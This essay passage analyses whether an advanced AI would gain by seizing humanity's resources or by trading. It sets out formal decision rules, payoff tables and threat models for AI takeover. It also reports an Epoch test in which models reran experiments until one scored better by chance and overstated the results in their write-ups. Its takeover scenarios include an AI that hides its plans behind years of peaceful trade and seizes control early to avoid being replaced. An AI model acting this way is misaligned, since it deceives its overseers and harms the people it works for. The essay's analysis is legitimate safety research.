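*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the whole process by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their results with a method in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, and the two models had never seen it.

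Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. A controller that relied on such models would need someone who could check their work, and it would have lost that skill along with others.

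Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper could not match its result. Fable 5 could not match it either when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The written method was evidently not enough, much as Soviet designs were not enough for the untrained steelworkers at Tangshan. This was an early test of one method, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

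Results on ordinary office work are less extreme. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to people. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. These scores don't measure how much of an employee's value a model provides. A report with one serious error may be worth nothing if nobody catches it, but if an experienced colleague can fix it in ten minutes, the model has done nearly all the work.

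These results fit the argument about measurement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that many tests showing rapid progress use tasks where success is easy to verify. An AI can retry such a task until it succeeds. Much of what a firm's staff know is how to tell whether something has worked.

The evidence suggests that a controller with today's best models could replace much of a firm's coding and a growing part of its technical judgment. It would still need people to set directions and catch mistakes. In the production function, that puts H for software well above 0.2 and well below 1, and nobody has measured it more precisely.

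### Robots, energy and chips

Most of an economy's know-how is outside software. Nurses, electricians and machine operators work with their hands, and an AI model that can describe a repair still needs a robot to do it. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines the work requires. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) relaxes his separate assumption that all types of task take the same amount of computing to automate. Seeing, moving and handling objects feel easy to people but can take enormous amounts of computing. If the amount required is high enough relative to the computing available, people keep doing the physical bottleneck work for a long time, or indefinitely if computing stops growing.

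The amount of computing available could limit AI even in mental work. The same paper cites an estimate that the world's AI chips could perform about 10²² operations a second in 2025. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. By those figures, the chips could match between ten thousand and a million brains, in a world with billions of workers. The comparison is crude, because AI can do many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses and the stock of chips has grown since. But it shows how someone could have a capable model and still lack the computing to replace a country's workforce with it.

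Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, a formal reply to Restrepo, that materials, space and energy could limit output even if AI could do all the work. They also doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper as quickly as before. Yearly improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although AI chips have kept improving for longer.

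Better algorithms can make up for some of this, and a controller can copy them, whereas it has to make or seize each chip. According to Thompson and colleagues, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

An analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. This comparison assumes there are people to employ. A controller that had lost its staff would automate even at much higher prices, and the extra cost would reduce the fraction it could use.

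Replacement labour also depends on the economy it is supposed to run. Suppose a fifth of a controller's AI chips fail each year. After three years it would have about half of them left, and half as much labour, unless someone kept making new ones. If the controller drove away the engineers and suppliers behind TSMC's chip factories, or the crews who keep the power on, before its own machines could do their work, it would gradually lose the AI labour meant to replace everyone else.

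### Which inputs move the result most

Suppose a new controller keeps 80% of the physical capital and keeps or replaces half of the know-how. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1 / (0.35/0.8 + 0.65/0.5), or 58% of its former level. The table changes one input at a time to show which guesses matter.

| Input | Range tried | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how kept or replaced | 10% to 90% | 14% to 86% |
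| Cost of replacement and upkeep, as a share of output | 60% to zero | 23% to 58% |
| Share of output relevant to the goal | 50% to 100% | 29% to 58% |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0 to 1 | 50% to 59% |
| Physical capital kept | 60% to 100% | 53% to 61% |

The estimated fraction depends most on how much of the know-how the new controller has, and next on what know-how costs to replace. Uncertainty about the elasticity changes the estimate much less, at least when the controller has half of the know-how or more.

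Physical capital matters little here because know-how is scarcer. Keeping all of the physical capital instead of 60% would raise output by about 17 percentage points if the controller had 90% of the know-how, but by only half a percentage point if it had 10%.

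## What this does to the resource-acquisition argument

The argument that an advanced AI would take what people have depends on four premises:

1. More resources help with most goals.
2. What other people hold is still useful after someone takes it.
3. Taking it is better than trading for it or building one's own.
4. The agent is able to take it.

Intangible capital doesn't affect the first premise. An agent can calculate more digits of pi with more computers, whether it steals, buys or builds them.

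Intangible capital weakens the claim that seized resources stay useful. Land and servers usually stay useful, but routines, customer relationships and skill often don't. It also weakens the claim that seizing resources is better than the alternatives. A clinic that subscribes to the dental firm's software benefits from the knowledge of all twenty engineers, while a thief may get none of it. An agent that wants only the code can copy it and leave the firm alone.

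Whether the agent is able to take anything depends mostly on weapons, computer security and politics.

### A model of an agent that takes resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action can use up resources, produce new ones or change the region's state. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions:

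U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Suppose people live in a region that the agent doesn't care about, so its utility is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for that region that produces new resources and gives back any it borrows, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if such a plan would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from the people's region.

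An agent that cares a little about the region may not care enough to protect it. If the best and worst outcomes there differ by 5 units of utility, the agent still gains by extracting the region's resources whenever they would add more than 5 units elsewhere.

A toy universe made of bits illustrates the result. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which ruins the bit permanently but yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns all or all but one of the bits there, provided that other regions have enough 0s to change. Even in a region it cares about, it burns or changes nearly every 0.

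Every bit yields the same energy, no matter how people arranged it. The general model is more flexible, since its resources can include technology and the modeller specifies what each action yields. For example, seizing a software firm could yield servers but no working support desk. The theorems therefore show what a perfectly rational agent would do if taking other people's assets produced a surplus, but they don't prove that those assets are useful.

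Even a small surplus is enough for the agent to burn every bit in the people's region. Suppose that burning a bit there uses up 0.3 units because the people resist. If each bit yields 1 unit, the agent gains 0.7 per bit. If most of the value is lost and each bit yields only 0.4, the agent gains 0.1 per bit and still burns them all. Losses protect the region only if they push the yield below 0.3.

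Benson-Tilsen and Soares think taking over Earth would produce a surplus because Earth is rich in energy. Each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. At that rate, the world's land receives more energy in a day than people use in a year. This sunlight doesn't depend on what anyone knows, although collecting it takes equipment and someone to maintain it. They also reject the idea that an agent would leave Earth alone because space has more energy, since the agent could collect energy from both.

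The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has advantages that a real one would lack. It knows the result of every action, so its attempts never fail, and it loses nothing by waiting. It is also the only such agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it would trade as long as trade brought in more than force, but they expect this to last only if it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

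### When taking pays

A more realistic rule includes the chance of failure and the value of trade. An agent should take what others hold if:

(p × f × V) − C > G

Here p is the chance of success, V is the total value of what others hold, and f is the fraction of that value that is usable. C is the cost of the conflict, including what the agent could lose if it failed, and G is what it would gain by trading instead. The table applies the rule to an agent that still needs people and to one whose machines can do most of the work people do.

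| | Agent needs people | Machines do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 90% |
| Usable fraction | 10% | 30% |
| Total value | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of conflict | 30 | 30 |
| Gain from taking | 20 | 240 |
| Gain from trade | 100 | 100 |
| Better choice | Trade | Take |

The 10% is within the range estimated earlier for an economy whose staff have gone. The 30% is roughly what the captured assets alone would contribute if the controller had its own labour.

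Taking is better when the usable fraction is above (G + C) / (p × V). That threshold is 26% for the agent that needs people and 14% for the agent with machines.

The threshold can be much lower. Suppose an agent has little to sell and would gain only 10 from trade, but is strong enough that a conflict would cost it 5 and succeed 90% of the time. Taking is then better than trading if the usable fraction is above 1.7%. For comparison, 1% of the world's output is more than $1 trillion a year, which exceeds any company's revenue. Such an agent could ruin nearly all of the economy and still gain more than it would from trade, as long as the part it kept could run without the rest.

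However, greater total wealth doesn't always make seizure more attractive than trade, because the gains from trade and the losses from conflict also tend to grow with the size of an economy. A larger economy has more to sell and can usually defend itself better.

An agent could also take only the most useful assets. If data centers are worth 40 and are 90% usable after seizure, an attempt to seize them with a 90% chance of success is worth about 32. Subtracting the conflict's cost of 10 leaves an expected gain of about 22. But some people would refuse to deal with the agent afterward, and if it lost more than 22 of its 100 in gains from trade as a result, it would have done better to rent the data centers.

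### The case for trade

Powerful people and countries mostly buy what they want from weaker ones. The United States, for example, imports medical devices from Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. The United States could easily occupy the factories, but war is expensive, and most of what Costa Rica has to offer is its people's work. The occupiers would have to run the factories with workers who resented them, and the devices would probably get worse.

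The economist Robin Hanson argues that law could protect people even from much more capable machines. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among such machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, because interest rates have long been high. At 5% a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $115,000 in fifty years.

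Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to make trade with AI systems possible. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it and can keep anything it earns, so an AI with goals of its own has little to lose by attacking. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe the situation with these payoffs:

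| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then exchange a vaccine design for computing time. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

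This calculation ignores discounting: a gain next year is usually worth less than the same gain now. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed, but if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The total can reach 5,000 only if the discount per exchange is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if the two sides trade every day, but less than 1% a year if they trade once a month.

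Trade also doesn't remove the danger of war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein see this as another reason for legal rights, which would signal that people intend to cooperate.

Intangible capital strengthens their case. In another of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than 40%. Now suppose each side starts with 50% of the resources, and the winner can use only a quarter of what it captures. After the destruction, the winner still has 40% of its own and can use 10% from the loser, for a total of 50%. Each side can then expect only 25% from war.

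This matters most if the AI is stronger. If it had a 90% chance of winning and everything it captured were useful, it could expect 72 from war, so it could threaten war to get more than its half. If only a quarter of what it captured were useful, it could expect 45, which is less than it already has.

There is also some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither side could replace the other with machines.

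### When land is worth more than skill

Salib and Goldstein recognize that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. They think people could remain useful even if AI became better at every job, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do a tax return that she could finish in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its computing power for harder work.

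The result depends on whether the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, or something they don't, such as AI chips. Salib and Goldstein say an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on, since pay could fall to the cost of the computing that would do the same work.

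People whose work had lost its value would have to live on what they owned, and much of that would be easier to seize than skill. An invader can keep land and mineral deposits even if skilled workers quit. If the United States had a machine workforce, it could use Costa Rica's rivers and farmland without anyone's help. It would also lose less by ending trade, because its machines could make the medical devices it imports. In the decision rule, the usable fraction would rise and the gain from trade would fall.

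*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about Hanson's views, suggests as a first approximation that powerful creatures would take someone's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Its author at first doubted that law would protect people from far more powerful AI, but later partly accepted Hanson's view.

This approximation ignores the option of buying or renting the property. Suppose a farmer earns $1,000 a year from a field, and an AI could earn $5,000 by covering it with solar panels. The AI could rent the field for $2,000, and both would be better off. Stealing the field would save the AI only the $2,000 rent, so theft would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. Replacing human skill removes one obstacle to theft, but the owner's legal and physical protection would remain.

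### What might still restrain a powerful AI

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks how an AI far more capable than any person would behave if it cared nothing for people. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only part of what people produce, because they can move production to a rival's territory.

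If people can't leave, the AI can take everything at once or tax them every year. Taxing is better for the AI if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, and s is what it can take in each later year, when people have little reason to produce. T is the yearly tax. δ is how much the AI values getting something next year compared with getting it now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the AI will tax if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a digital system to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan.

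If machines keep the zinc mines running after people have lost everything, s might rise to 25, and the AI would refrain from taking everything only if δ were at least 0.93. If s rose above 30, the AI would take everything no matter how patient it was. Thompson rules this out by assuming that taxes bring in more than the AI could take each year after plundering people, which is reasonable while the AI depends on people's work.

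In this model, even a patient AI leaves people enough to keep them working, much as Germany did in occupied France, but it does not trade with them.

Thompson finds a reason for trade when an AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can refuse to mine more zinc than they need unless the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. He adapted this idea from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. This tactic gives people bargaining power over their future work, but not over land or machines that already exist.

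People would have that bargaining power as long as an AI needed them to make its chips and keep its power stations running. The protection might be uneven, because the AI would need chip engineers much more directly than dentists. But the engineers need dentists too, and they have families and suppliers, so the AI could depend on a very large group of people.

Salib and Goldstein mention that even after people's skills lose their value, people could keep some of this protection by setting up a "dead hand" system that would destroy valuable resources if an AI took over. Skilled staff can impose a similar loss on a hostile controller just by leaving, but destroying a data center would take explosives or something equally dangerous.

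Rival AIs could also restrain one another, since each would have reason to worry about a neighbour that was growing by theft. But they could also agree to divide people's property among themselves. Competition protects people and their know-how better than it protects land, because people can move to another territory.

AI systems that owned property would also want property rights to be secure. Newer systems would eventually overtake them, so they might hesitate to set a precedent for taking property from less capable owners. But they could protect each other's property without protecting people's. In 1832, for example, Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery and went on protecting the settlers' own property. People would be safer if they owned shares in the same companies as the AI systems, because cancelling some shareholders' rights would then alarm the others.

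Thompson suggests that an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, although it might harm them by accident. This is true only if the AI also has no use for their land or energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that this condition is hard to meet, because even a small surplus would give their agent a reason to act.

### Easy and costly takeovers

If an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways, most of these considerations would hardly matter. It would succeed almost every time, so it could ignore the consequences of failure. If it were reluctant to lie or kill, it might just choose another method, and even an agent that cared little about extra resources might take them because doing so would be so easy.

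A weaker AI would have to weigh how much it valued success, failure and the best peaceful alternative. Its goal would also have to last long enough, since an agent whose task ends next week has no use for a takeover that takes a year. Suppose failure is worth 0. The table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, first if a takeover preserves everything the AI values and then if it destroys a fifth of it.

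| Value of the peaceful alternative | Chance needed if success is worth 100 | Chance needed if success is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 88% |
| 40 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 13% |

Losing know-how deters the AI most when it does well in peacetime. The loss means that an AI that expects 70 from peace must be 18 percentage points more confident of winning before it fights, while one that expects only 10 must be about 3 points more confident. Intangible capital is therefore weak protection against an AI that has little to gain from peace or is almost certain to win.

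### Waiting for replacements

An agent that loses little by waiting may trade with people until it can replace them. Suppose the agent that needed people in the earlier example would have the other agent's machines after ten years. It gains 5 a year from trade, which is worth 100 if the trade lasts forever and the agent discounts the future at 5% a year. It could gain 20 by taking what people hold immediately, or it could trade for ten years and then gain 240 by taking it.

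The best choice also depends on whether the agent expects to last that long. AI companies often replace old models, and a replacement might not share the agent's goals. The table assumes the agent is safe from replacement once it has taken over.

| Chance of replacement each year | Take now | Trade for ten years, then take | Trade forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 186 | 100 |
| 20% | 20 | 31 | 16 |
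| 30% | 20 | 14 | 10 |

An agent in no danger of replacement would wait before seizing control. For ten years, it might behave exactly like one that intended to trade forever, so a long record of peaceful trade would be weak evidence about its plans. An agent with a 30% chance of replacement each year would seize control at once, even though it would lose most of what it wanted.

Making AI systems more secure gives them less reason to attack early, but it also gives them time to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger if an AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared a conflict or gained anything from trade. They propose legal duties, such as bans on improving itself without human oversight and on buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation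 might not have caused any harm yet.

They also argue that, at worst, giving AIs rights would only delay a conflict that would have happened anyway. This is convincing if an AI without rights would attack immediately, but less so if it already had good reasons to wait, because property and contracts could help it prepare.

### Buying instead of seizing

An AI could also acquire resources by buying them, which would preserve much more intangible capital. Suppose the dental software firm is worth $10 million to its owners and $14 million to an AI that could run it better. If the AI pays $12 million, it gains $2 million and gets the contracts, the brand and a staff who still have jobs. If it broke into the office instead, it would get some used servers, and the police would investigate.

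Buying a firm doesn't guarantee that its staff will stay, as the startup acquisitions showed. Today, an AI would also need a person or a company to own the firm for it. But if that owner were willing to follow the AI's advice, the AI could control the business without the staff noticing much change.

Small advantages could eventually give such an AI a great deal of control. If it started with 0.1% of the world's wealth and its wealth grew 20% a year faster than everyone else's, it would own half after 38 years, or after 17 years if its wealth grew 50% faster. Governments could slow it with taxes and limits on ownership, and many people would refuse to sell their homes or companies. But an AI that had bought chip factories and power stations would depend less on people, so lawful purchases could also make a later seizure easier.

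An AI could hurt people by buying resources lawfully, even if it never seized any. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson notes that someone who wants a sea view may lose it to richer buyers, and that the problem is smaller if those buyers prefer mountains. An AI might not care about either view, but it would need electricity and land for its data centers. If it bid up their prices, landowners could sell at a profit, but people who rented their homes and lived on wages would have to pay more.
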